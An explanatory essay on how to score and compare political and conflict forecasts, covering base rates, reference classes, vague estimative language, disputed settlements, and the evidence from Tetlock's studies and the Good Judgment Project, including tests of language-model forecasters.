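The researchers behind VIEWS, an early-warning system for political violence, run forecasting contests that include simple baselines. In one round, entrants predicted how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Most of the models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change, according to a paper on the next round, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025).

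For that round, 13 teams forecast monthly deaths from July 2024 to June 2025, submitting their final forecasts in late June 2024. They could forecast for every country, for squares about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East, or both. About 87% of the monthly totals for countries were zero, as were 99% of those for squares. Teams submitted a spread of possible death tolls for each case. The main score, where lower is better, extends the Brier score to numbers. For every possible toll, it squares the gap between the forecast probability that the true toll would be no higher and the outcome (1 if it was no higher, 0 if it was higher), then adds up the results.

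In an example from Hegre and colleagues, one forecaster gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while a second gives equal chances to no deaths and 120. Lower scores are better. In a quiet month, with no deaths, the first scores about 1 and the second about 30. In a month with 101 deaths, the first scores about 82 and the second about 30. If half the months are quiet, the second forecaster wins, averaging 30 against 41. If 87% are quiet, the first wins, averaging about 12 against 30. The ranking depends on the share of quiet months, even though both forecasts stay the same.

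The organisers tried several baselines on data from 2018 to 2023. At the country level, forecasting zero deaths everywhere had an average score of 56.8, where lower is better. Repeating each country's last known monthly toll did better than that in every year from 2018 to 2021, but it averaged 158.2 overall because its errors were very large in 2023, when it used the October 2022 toll as the forecast for every month. The best baseline, Conflictology, treats each of a country's past 12 monthly tolls as an equally likely forecast, and it averaged 49.4. "No change" therefore isn't always the strongest simple baseline, and a model that beats one version of it may do worse than another.

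As of February 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that Conflictology was leading the live rankings for both countries and squares, closely followed at the country level by two statistical models. The contest still had months to run. The organisers had added this baseline after the contest opened, so they did not use it for official scoring, although one team had been using the same idea from the start.

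If a country has had no deaths for 12 months, Conflictology, the leading forecast, gives a zero chance of any in the coming months. It therefore could not warn of a war starting in a peaceful country, which is what governments most want from an early-warning system. A good average score can hide this weakness because so few wars start. The average also depends heavily on a few large wars. Nine of the ten worst monthly scores for the zero-deaths baseline came from Ethiopia and Ukraine.

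### Language models and escalation

None of the 13 teams in that contest entered a large language model, though two used related neural networks on conflict data. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) separately tested two language models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 660 monthly cases from 22 countries. Both models were old by the standards of late 2026. They had to predict whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of a recent baseline, which happened in 20% of cases. In the main test, they received only the country's name and the dates.

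Llama forecast escalation in all 210 cases across seven countries with little English-language news coverage relative to the amount of violence. Its F1 score of 0.403 was what anyone would get by always answering yes. GPT-4o never forecast escalation in Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland. It missed all five escalations, so its F1 score was zero, but a developer could truthfully report that it was right 96% of the time.

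The F1 score depends on the base rate too. Always answering yes scored 0.403 in the seven little-covered countries, where 25% of cases escalated, but 0.080 in the four countries where 4% did. An F1 of 0.40 may therefore show no skill in the first group and a good deal in the second. Overall, a simple statistical model using 11 figures about recent violence scored 0.402, Llama scored 0.374, and GPT-4o scored 0.333, which was no better than always answering yes.

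When Nemkova added recent counts of violent events to the prompts, both language models got worse overall. The statistical model had an advantage because its data were richer and included death tolls. The language models also had no news search, and the results can't be extended to the forecasting systems of late 2026. But those systems need to be compared with a statistical model too. Another simple baseline is the system with its language model removed. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

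### Choosing the comparison class

A base rate depends on which cases count as comparable, and the unit of measurement alone can change it severalfold. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on forecasting conflict deaths, reports that 40% of countries had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. Over the same year, only 8.9% of the small squares covering Africa and part of the Middle East had one. Always predicting "no deaths" would have been right for 60% of the countries and 91% of the squares.

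The base rate also depends on how the event is defined. In Nemkova's test, escalation occurred in 40% of months in Haiti but only 10% in Ukraine, which had far more deaths, because Ukraine's recent baseline was already so high that exceeding it by 30% was unusual. Researchers can also raise the base rate by choosing countries already in conflict. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) tests escalation forecasts on Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, where 21% of its 310 cases escalated. Always answering "no" would be right in 79% of those cases, so an accuracy of 79% would show no skill.

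Narrower classes are usually more relevant, but they contain fewer cases. In the Task Force's worldwide test, the rate of outbreaks was 11% for countries in the top tenth for risk, 7% for the top fifth, and 1.7% for all countries. A country in the top tenth belongs to all three classes. The 11% rate is based on just 14 outbreaks. An analyst who narrowed the class further, for example to factional democracies in one region after a disputed election, would soon have almost no cases left.

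Many strategic questions have no agreed reference class. To estimate the chance that China will blockade Taiwan before 2030, an analyst could count years since 1949, past crises over Taiwan, or blockades by great powers elsewhere. These would give very different rates, and analysts who agree on all the facts can disagree about which to use. Their choice can determine whether a forecaster appears skilled. If someone gives a blockade a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.01. That looks good against a class with a 20% rate, which would score 0.04, but very poor against one with a 2% rate, which would score 0.0004. It is safest to fix several plausible classes before the outcomes are known and report the results against all of them.

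### Scoring change and quiet separately

A single average can hide whether a forecaster predicted the rare events. Here are the Brier scores for the coup example, split by whether a coup occurred.

| Forecast | All cases | Coups | Quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every country | 0.0196 | 0.960 | 0.0004 |
| Warning system (15.5% or 0.2%) | 0.0172 | 0.742 | 0.0024 |
| 90% for every country | 0.794 | 0.010 | 0.810 |

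The warning system reduces the error on coups by 23% but makes errors slightly larger in quiet years. Giving every country a 90% chance of a coup produces by far the best score on coups, so those cases alone are not a fair test of a forecaster. "No change" is also a useless baseline there, because it is wrong by definition whenever change occurs. It also helps to sort cases by what was visible beforehand, such as whether a country was already at war. Always predicting war can score well among countries already at war, where it amounts to forecasting "no change", but it scores badly among peaceful countries, because most stay peaceful. Results for peaceful countries are therefore a better test of whether a forecaster can predict new wars.

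Anyone claiming to forecast rare events should therefore report how much their forecasts outperform the best simple baseline, counting the market price as a baseline if there is one. They should report this separately for cases where change occurred and cases where it didn't.

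## How do vague questions and disputed outcomes distort the score?

A Brier score needs a probability for each forecast and a 1 or 0 for its outcome. Many political forecasts have neither. For example, an analyst writes that a government "may well" fall, and afterwards people disagree about whether it did. The scorer then has to choose both numbers, and different choices can give the same forecasts a good score or a bad one.

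### What does "serious possibility" mean?

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that agreed the wording. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

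No attack came. The same words could fairly be read as a forecast of 20%, Kent's 65%, or 80%, which would have given Brier scores of 0.04, 0.42, and 0.64 respectively.

The same problem may have affected the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Military planners put the chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the assessment later said they had expected people to take the phrase as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

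Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75% for "probable" and 93% for "almost certain". Colleagues he called "poets" objected that this gave language false precision. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials what percentage each expression conveyed. The results suggest that Kent was right about some words. For "probably", 90% of the analysts answered within 10 points of the most common answer, 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% were within 10 points of the most common answer. A scorer can therefore translate "probably" into a number with little distortion, but has no good way to translate "serious possibility", "might" or "could".

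### Explaining a miss

Vague wording also lets forecasters decide later what they meant. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suspected that analysts remember "may occur" as having meant "probable" if the event happened and "improbable" if it didn't. They thought this was usually an honest mistake. People misremember numbers too. In Tetlock's study of political experts, the experts remembered their own probabilities as about 10 to 15 points closer to what had happened than they really were.

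Tetlock also collected the defences experts used after a miss. Some said they had been almost right because the event nearly went the other way, and others said only the timing was off. Some blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen, or said the conditions they had assumed never came about. Some held that politics is too unpredictable for a miss to mean much. Others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it.

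Forecasters who say they were almost right can be correct. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, so someone who had predicted a vote to leave Canada was almost right. But forecasters whose predictions come true seldom say that they were almost wrong. If a scorer forgives near misses without also discounting narrow hits, everyone's record improves, and the records of people who make bold predictions improve most.

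The defence that a forecast was merely early is hardest to reject when the forecast has no date. "The regime will fall" can't be shown to be wrong while the regime survives, since it may still fall next year. Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts had dates, so his defence that his model had been early could at least be checked.

### A perfect record under two rules

The American historian Allan Lichtman forecasts US presidential elections with 13 true-or-false statements, which he calls keys. If enough of them are false, he predicts that the party in the White House will lose. He used the keys to pick Al Gore in 2000 and Donald Trump in 2016, and counted both forecasts as correct. But Gore won the popular vote and lost the presidency, while Trump did the reverse.

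| Election | Lichtman's pick | Popular vote | Presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Gore | Gore | Bush |
| 2016 | Trump | Clinton | Trump |
| 2024 | Harris | Trump | Trump |

In the other eight elections from 1984 to 2020, his pick won both the popular vote and the presidency. Nine of his ten forecasts through 2020 were therefore right if the keys predict the popular vote, and nine were right if they predict who becomes president. He gets ten out of ten only by using the popular vote for 2000 and the presidency for 2016. His 2024 forecast was wrong under either rule.

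Lichtman says that before the 2016 election he changed what his keys predict, from the popular vote to the winner, but The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* disputes this. In July 2016, INFORMS's *Who holds the keys to the White House?* (2016) treated the keys as a forecast of the popular vote. PBS reported that Lichtman had predicted that Trump would win both the popular vote and the election. The announcement from Lichtman's university, American University's *Historian’s Prediction* (2016), carries a correction stating that the keys predict the winner and not the popular vote.

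Lichtman's reason for the change is sensible. According to iMediaEthics' *Did Professor Allan Lichtman Correctly Predict the Winner*, he argues that the country's demographics have changed the relationship between the popular vote and the result. That would justify a new rule for later elections, but what the 2016 forecast meant still depends on what he had published by election day.

Lichtman also said the day after the vote, in WVTF's *American University Historian on Election Results* (2016), that he had qualified a prediction for the first time, because Trump was such an unusual candidate. He could have pointed to the same qualification if Clinton had won. If he had stated a probability, readers could have seen how much weight he gave the qualification.

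### Scoring real intelligence reports

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that works for the US government, tried to score vague forecasts as written. Their paper, *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), covers 237 predicted events from 14 documents. Two of the documents were declassified US intelligence estimates, and the rest came from the private publishers Stratfor and Jane's. Several people read each document and estimated the probability it implied for each event, setting aside their own beliefs, and the researchers averaged these estimates. Other people, who had not seen the documents, then judged whether the events had happened.

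One estimate stated that outside powers were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Two readers took this to mean an 80% or 85% chance that they wouldn't be. One judge ruled that outside powers had been a major driver, and the other couldn't say. The researchers accepted a verdict if one judge gave it and nobody disagreed, so this counted as a miss. Readers also inferred chances of 70%, 30% and 50% that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The judges gave opposite verdicts on whether it had, so that forecast could not be counted as a hit or a miss.

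The researchers could score 187 events. The inferred probabilities were fairly well calibrated, differing from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. Discrimination looked poor, since events that happened had an average inferred probability of 74%, compared with 52% for events that didn't.

Lehner and colleagues argue that the low discrimination comes largely from what authors choose to write about. Reports on difficult subjects leave out the obvious and mostly mention things the author thinks likely, so 61% of the forecasts fell between 70% and 90%. This is a good reason not to compare the reports' discrimination with that of forecasters who answer a fixed list of questions. But readers of the reports still get only the forecasts they contain. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, a later comparison with a prediction market, found that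 reading such reports did not make people's own forecasts more accurate on average.

Most readers inferred the probabilities years after the events, so they may have read confidence into forecasts they knew had come true. To check, the researchers had readers assess three documents at the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same and discrimination was better, so hindsight probably didn't inflate the main results. However, these documents supplied only 52 events.

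Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did not have to guess the probabilities because the analysts they studied had recorded them. These analysts covered the Middle East and Africa at the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises Canada's government. They attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts for internal use, but the finished reports left the probabilities out. The study scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes.

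The Brier score was 0.074. Always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240, so the analysts' skill was about 0.69. Mandel and Barnes broke the score down as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 (variation in the outcomes) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error)

Yirka (2014) stated in the news report *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that the unit was "right 76 percent of the time". The 76% is actually the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained (0.182 divided by 0.240). Of the forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%.

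Even 94% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. One published example gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and a forecast of "no change" would usually be right on such a question. Mandel and Barnes did not test the analysts against that baseline, but they did have experts sort the questions by difficulty. Discrimination was still very good on the harder questions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.913, compared with 0.966 on the easier ones.

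The main score also leaves out the vaguest forecasts. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because the analyst used a word such as "could" or "might". Among those with a number, about 20% had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. Mandel and Barnes checked whether the ambiguous outcomes mattered by giving them values of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 instead of 0 or 1, which raised the Brier score to 0.090.

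That check is more lenient than it looks, because no forecast can score worse than 0.25 against an outcome of 0.5, whereas a 90% forecast of something that didn't happen scores 0.81. But even if the analysts had done no better on the ambiguous fifth than someone who always answers 50%, their overall score would have been about 0.11, still far better than 0.240.

In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), even more forecasts were impossible to score. Only 2,013 of 3,622, or 56%, could be scored, and the analysts again did very well on those. Anyone who quotes their accuracy should quote the 56% too, because an organisation can raise its measured accuracy by being vague whenever it is unsure.

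### Who decides what happened?

Prediction markets publish their settlement criteria in advance, but traders still dispute outcomes. On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. People who had bet on Polymarket that the United States would invade Venezuela expected to be paid. Under the rules, the bet would pay out only if the United States began a military offensive intended to establish control over some part of the country. Polymarket announced that a raid to seize Maduro did not qualify by itself, although President Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela.

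The decision follows the rules closely. But a forecaster who gave an invasion an 80% chance, because they could see that Washington was about to use force, would get a score of 0.64. Someone who understood the situation less well, expected nothing to happen and said 5% would get 0.0025, which is a much better score.

Polymarket usually leaves disputed outcomes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who get one vote per token and may also have bets on the outcome. In March 2025 these voters settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. They ruled that it had, but the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its own clarification of the rules, but gave no refunds. A forecasting test that used this ruling would lower the scores of people who correctly predicted that there would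 be no deal before April.

Careful judges with nothing at stake also disagree. In the MITRE study, when two judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If the judges were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each was right about 88% of the time, because 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. The two Canadian judges assessed the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90%, so by the same calculation each was right about 95% of the time. Both accuracy estimates are too high if the judges shared mistakes, for example by relying on the same inaccurate news report.

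Language models now do some of this work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reported in early 2026 that its AI agents had written 1,499 questions and settled them several months later. It estimated that about 96% of the questions were clear enough to settle and about 95% of the settlements were correct. The accuracy estimate is close to the one for the Canadian experts, and an AI judge is far cheaper, so tests can include many more questions. But FutureSearch's questions were written to be settled, unlike the sentences in an intelligence report, so the similar estimates don't show that the AI is as good a judge as the experts.

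When an AI judges an AI's forecasts, the judge's mistakes can raise the forecaster's score if both misread a question in the same way. A model that takes "invasion" to include a raid will give an invasion a higher probability before the raid and will also be more likely to rule afterwards that one occurred. Two models trained on similar data can share the same misreading. It would be safer to use judges who can't see the forecasts, as MITRE did, and to have people re-judge a random sample of the questions.

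### What wrong settlements do to the score

Suppose a judge records the wrong outcome for a fraction e of the questions, at random. For a forecast of p, one possible outcome gives a squared error of (1 − p)² and the other gives p². These always add up to 2(p − 0.5)² + 0.5. A wrong settlement swaps one for the other, so on average:

Recorded score = (1 − 2e) × true score + 2e(p − 0.5)² + e/2

If a forecaster gives a 95% chance to each of a set of events that happen 95% of the time, the expected score is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475 when every settlement is correct. If 5% of the settlements are wrong, the recorded score is 0.9 × 0.0475 + 0.1 × 0.2025 + 0.025, or about 0.088, which is almost double even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

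Errors would matter less if they hurt everyone equally. They don't, because the middle term grows as a forecast moves away from 50%. When two forecasters give probabilities of p₁ and p₂, the e/2 cancels out and the expected gap between their scores becomes:

Recorded gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap + 2e[(p₁ − 0.5)² − (p₂ − 0.5)²]

The table compares the forecaster who says 95% with one who says 85% about the same events. Lower scores are better.

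| Settlements that are wrong | Forecaster who says 95% | Forecaster who says 85% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0475 | 0.0575 |
| 5% | 0.0880 | 0.0890 |
| 10% | 0.1285 | 0.1205 |

If 5% of the questions are settled wrongly, the better forecaster's lead almost disappears, and at 10% the worse forecaster wins. These errors make events that happen 95% of the time appear to happen 90.5% or 86% of the time, so forecasters score better by hedging toward those figures.

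Correcting for this kind of error made little difference to Lehner and colleagues' results. Among events with an inferred probability of about 90%, for instance, the share that happened rose from 80% to 84%. A change of this size matters little when checking whether reports are roughly calibrated, but it matters much more when ranking close rivals. The ForecastBench scores for superforecasters and the best AI systems differ by about 0.0006. With 1% of questions settled wrongly, a forecaster could fall behind an equally accurate rival by that much if its forecasts were somewhat bolder, with an average (p − 0.5)² of 0.15 instead of 0.12.

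Mistakes in judging outcomes are seldom random. A judge who finds no report of an event will tend to rule that it didn't happen, so secret arms shipments and covert attacks will often count as "no" even when they happened. This favours forecasters who give such events low probabilities. Adding more questions won't fix the bias, because the errors all favour the same forecasters.

### Rewriting a vague question

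Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct. Suppose a minister asks, "Will tension in the strait increase?", meaning the strait between China and Taiwan. Nobody could settle that as it stands. An analyst might replace it with these questions about the first half of 2027:

| Question | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| Will more Chinese military aircraft cross the strait's median line or enter Taiwan's air-defence zone than in the same months of 2026? | Daily counts from Taiwan's defence ministry |
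| Will China announce a live-fire exercise within 24 nautical miles of Taiwan's main island? | Official Chinese notices |
| Will fire between Chinese and Taiwanese forces kill anyone? | Reports by at least two of AP, Reuters and AFP |
| Will London insurers add the waters around Taiwan to their list of high-risk areas? | The list published by the insurers' Joint War Committee |

The analyst also has to decide in advance who will judge the answers and what happens if a source disappears. If Taiwan's ministry stops publishing its counts, the judge could cancel the question or switch to a named substitute. Cancelling could distort the score, because the ministry may stop publishing when tension rises, and the score would then leave out those periods.

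The rewriting loses some of what the minister wanted to know. People who had written intelligence reports told Lehner and colleagues that phrases such as "backing down" convey that a government has accepted less than it wanted, which precise criteria leave out. Tension could also rise while the aircraft count fell, if China were saving aircraft for an attack. With a fixed threshold, one extra flight can completely change the outcome. The four questions are also not independent, since a single crisis could make all the answers "yes".

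The analyst can keep some of the original meaning by adding a question about expert opinion. Twenty named specialists could rate the tension from 0 to 10 in January and again in July, without seeing the forecasts, and the question would be whether their median rating rises by at least one point. The analyst could settle it on the day the July ratings arrive. But it measures only the specialists' opinions of the tension, and they could all be wrong about what Beijing intends.

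## What did forecasting tournaments prove about people?

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these problems because someone other than the forecaster writes the questions, settles them and keeps the scores. Everyone answers with a probability, so nobody has to guess afterwards what a phrase like "may well" meant. Superforecasters, against whom developers now measure AI, were identified in a tournament that the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. It followed a study of experts that Tetlock had begun in the 1980s, which had much more discouraging results.

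### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and reported the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. Collins explains in a review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, that each question offered three outcomes, such as a government gaining strength at the next election, losing it or staying much the same. The experts divided ten points among the three to show how likely they thought each was.

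The experts did slightly better than a baseline that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were very poor. But they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends, and far worse than statistical models that predicted each figure from its own past values and from related figures.

Overconfidence alone can make a forecaster do worse than the chimp. Suppose things stay the same half the time, and each of the other two outcomes happens a quarter of the time. On Brier's original scale, where the worst score is 2, the chimp scores 0.667. Someone who is always certain that nothing will change picks the most likely outcome every time but scores 1.0. Someone who forecasts the true rates of 50%, 25% and 25% scores 0.625.

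That last score is only a little better than the chimp's, which supports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the question writers helped the chimp by offering three plausible outcomes. The chimp could not predict economic growth of a million per cent, for example, and experts would have beaten it more easily if it could. Caplan's objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the experts lost to the trend-extending rules, which were applied to the same three options.

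Tetlock also found that experts did no better in their own specialities than outside them. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, checked Tetlock's book while preparing *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Leech reported that the "dilettantes" in the book's main comparison were themselves experts with PhDs, forecasting outside their own area. If so, the comparison doesn't support the conclusion many readers drew, that talented amateurs can match experts.

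Style of thinking separated good forecasters from bad ones. Tetlock called people who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and people who combine many small ideas "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Yet the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme mistakes cancelled out, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Scoring experts one at a time can therefore badly underestimate what they know as a group.

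### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the US intelligence services, wanted to know how to get better forecasts from groups. It chose five university and industry teams to compete, as members of the winning team recall in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. The teams recruited their own forecasters, and IARPA set the questions. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. Scorers calculated a Brier score for each day the question was open, then averaged the daily scores.

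The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, attribute its success to training, teamwork and an algorithm that gave more weight to the best forecasters. The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. If the trained forecasters did better, training was the likely reason, because more motivated or intelligent people were no more likely to receive it.

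The superforecasters' advantage is harder to explain. Each year the project put the top 2% of participants together in elite teams, so their later results reflect a mix of ability, motivation and good teammates. Luck can't explain much of the advantage, though. According to AI Impacts, superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2%, whereas only about 2% of them would have stayed there the following year if luck alone had put them there. Their forecasts 300 days before a question closed were also more accurate than ordinary participants' forecasts 100 days before.

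The project beat the four other teams by 35% to 72%, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at the company Good Judgment. Good Judgment also puts the margin over the tournament's control group at more than 50%, on a page that Longterm Wiki has copied. These large margins compare whole systems, including the choice of forecasters and the algorithm, so they don't measure how much better one person forecasts than another.

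The algorithm's least obvious step is to push the crowd's average away from 50%, which researchers call extremizing. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies a 70% forecast. Their average is 70%. But someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds (7 to 3, three times over) and arrive at about 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would still be right. A simple formula covers both cases:

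New odds = (odds implied by the average)ᵃ

Here *a* is 1 if everyone has the same evidence and 3 if the three forecasters have entirely separate evidence. Most crowds fall somewhere in between, so researchers choose the value that would have worked best on earlier questions. Too high a value makes wrong forecasts much worse. For example, moving from 70% to 93% raises the squared error from 0.49 to 0.86 if the event doesn't happen.

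Extremizing makes less difference to the forecasts of people who already share their evidence. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that extremizing algorithms have not, in general, made superforecasters significantly more accurate.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. It goes back to a *Washington Post* column of 1 November 2013, in which David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepts.

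The usual source for the claim is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and colleagues. But the paper uses 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than 20% of these had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. He probably relied on other figures, perhaps from the previous year, which outsiders have not been able to identify.

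Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market on the intelligence services' classified network, where analysts traded points instead of money. The market's average error was 0.23, and the error of the project's best pooling method was 0.15. Calculated from the unrounded figures, the project's error was 34.7% lower, a larger difference than the one reported in the column.

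Leech and Yagudin note in their review that some of the project's other pooling methods did worse in the same study.

| How the project pooled its forecasts | Result against the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| Simple average | Notably worse |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Best algorithm, with weighting and extremizing | 34.7% less error |

When both sides used a prediction market, they performed about equally well. This suggests that the algorithm produced at least part of the 34.7% gap, and that the analysts would have narrowed it if someone had pooled their forecasts in the same way. Nobody has tested this. Other explanations are possible. For instance, the project paid its forecasters in gift cards, and the analysts may have given secret information too much weight.

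Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning algorithm from about twenty after seeing the results, which can make a lucky method look good. They answered that several of the others came within 2% of it. That largely removes the concern about luck, but it doesn't make the comparison fairer to the analysts, because all of these methods belonged to the project.

The winning crowd wasn't made up only of superforecasters either. Leech and Yagudin at first wrote that it was, as Mellers and Tetlock had in a 2017 paper. A reader, Oliver, objected that the algorithm had combined thousands of regular forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no pool of superforecasters alone, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their article.

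In their reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that there are no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, but they offer an indirect comparison. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the algorithm that had beaten the analysts' market the year before. This is reasonable evidence that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market too. But the two results come from different questions in different years, and failing to detect a difference does not show that there was none.

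The analysts in the market could choose their questions, so they may have been forecasting outside their fields. Christian Ruhl, replying to Leech and Yagudin, noted that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. Samotin and colleagues estimate that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the market over its lifetime.

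The market's accuracy also doesn't show how good the analysts' ordinary reports were. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had readers infer probabilities from 41 reports and found the market more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, replied that market forecasters choose to take part, can revise their forecasts and get clear feedback, while analysts who write urgent reports often can't revise them. He also found that the Brier scores of the readers' inferred forecasts varied widely, from 0.145 to 0.362, and almost exactly tracked the accuracy of the readers' own opinions (a correlation of 0.98). The scores may therefore have measured the readers as much as the reports.

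Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters won by about 3%. In what they considered the best published study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. So matching superforecasters does not show that an AI has beaten specialists. Yet Longterm Wiki, a reference site, still lists as a key point the stronger claim that superforecasters outperform CIA analysts with classified access by roughly 30%.

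### How the rules can create or hide an advantage

The comparison with the analysts was flawed mainly because only one side had a good pooling algorithm. The same problem can arise when comparing a single run of an AI model with the 2024 superforecaster median that ForecastBench uses. The fairest test pools both sides' forecasts in the same way and also reports how typical members of each side did.

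Whoever chooses the questions decides how much skill can affect the scores. If nearly all the questions are easy, everyone scores well, and if the outcomes are close to random, a good forecaster can't do much better than anyone else. IARPA had no stake in which team won, so its tournament is more credible than a company's test of its own product. But outsiders can't fully check the comparison with the analysts, because Good Judgment doesn't know which 139 of that year's 161 tournament questions the analysts also answered.

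The way a question is divided up also affects the answers. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 100%. When he split the question into detailed scenarios combining election results, referendums and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes, the better forecasters. A contest built from detailed scenarios could therefore rank people differently from one that asks the same thing simply.

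Letting forecasters choose which questions to answer can reverse their ranking. Suppose half the questions are easy, half are hard, and lower scores are better. Forecaster A would score 0.01 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones, and forecaster B would score 0.02 and 0.22. If A answers everything and B answers only the easy questions, A averages 0.105 and B averages 0.02, so B ranks higher despite being worse on both kinds of question. An organiser can prevent this by comparing forecasters only on questions they both answered. Even then, people who volunteer for forecasting contests may not be typical of their profession.

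Daily scoring rewards people who keep up with the news. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and ends in "yes". One forecaster says 70% on the first day and never updates, for an average score of 0.09. Another says 55% until day 40, when an announcement makes the outcome almost certain, and 99% from then on. The second forecaster wins with a lower average of 0.081, despite having been much less accurate while the outcome was in doubt. Quick updating is valuable to a ministry that wants a running estimate but much less useful to one that must decide on the first day, so a contest should also publish the scores for forecasts made at fixed times before the outcome.

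There is a subtler problem when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Leech and Yagudin note that averaging the daily scores for each question, and then averaging across questions, can reward forecasters for exaggerating. Suppose a parliament will vote on day 10, with a 20% chance of passing a law. If it does, the question closes and the first ten days make up the whole score. If it doesn't, the question stays open until day 100 and those ten days make up only a tenth of the score. A forecaster who says *p* for the first ten days, and 0% after a failed vote, expects a score of:

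0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × 0.1 × p²

Reporting the honest 20% gives a score of 0.131, while the best possible report, about 71%, gives 0.057. The Good Judgment Project rewarded its poll forecasters by this measure, but both prediction markets used a different reward. Goldstein and colleagues then used the measure to compare them all. Leech and Yagudin think this incentive could have affected the poll forecasts, but nobody has measured how much of the 34.7% it might explain.

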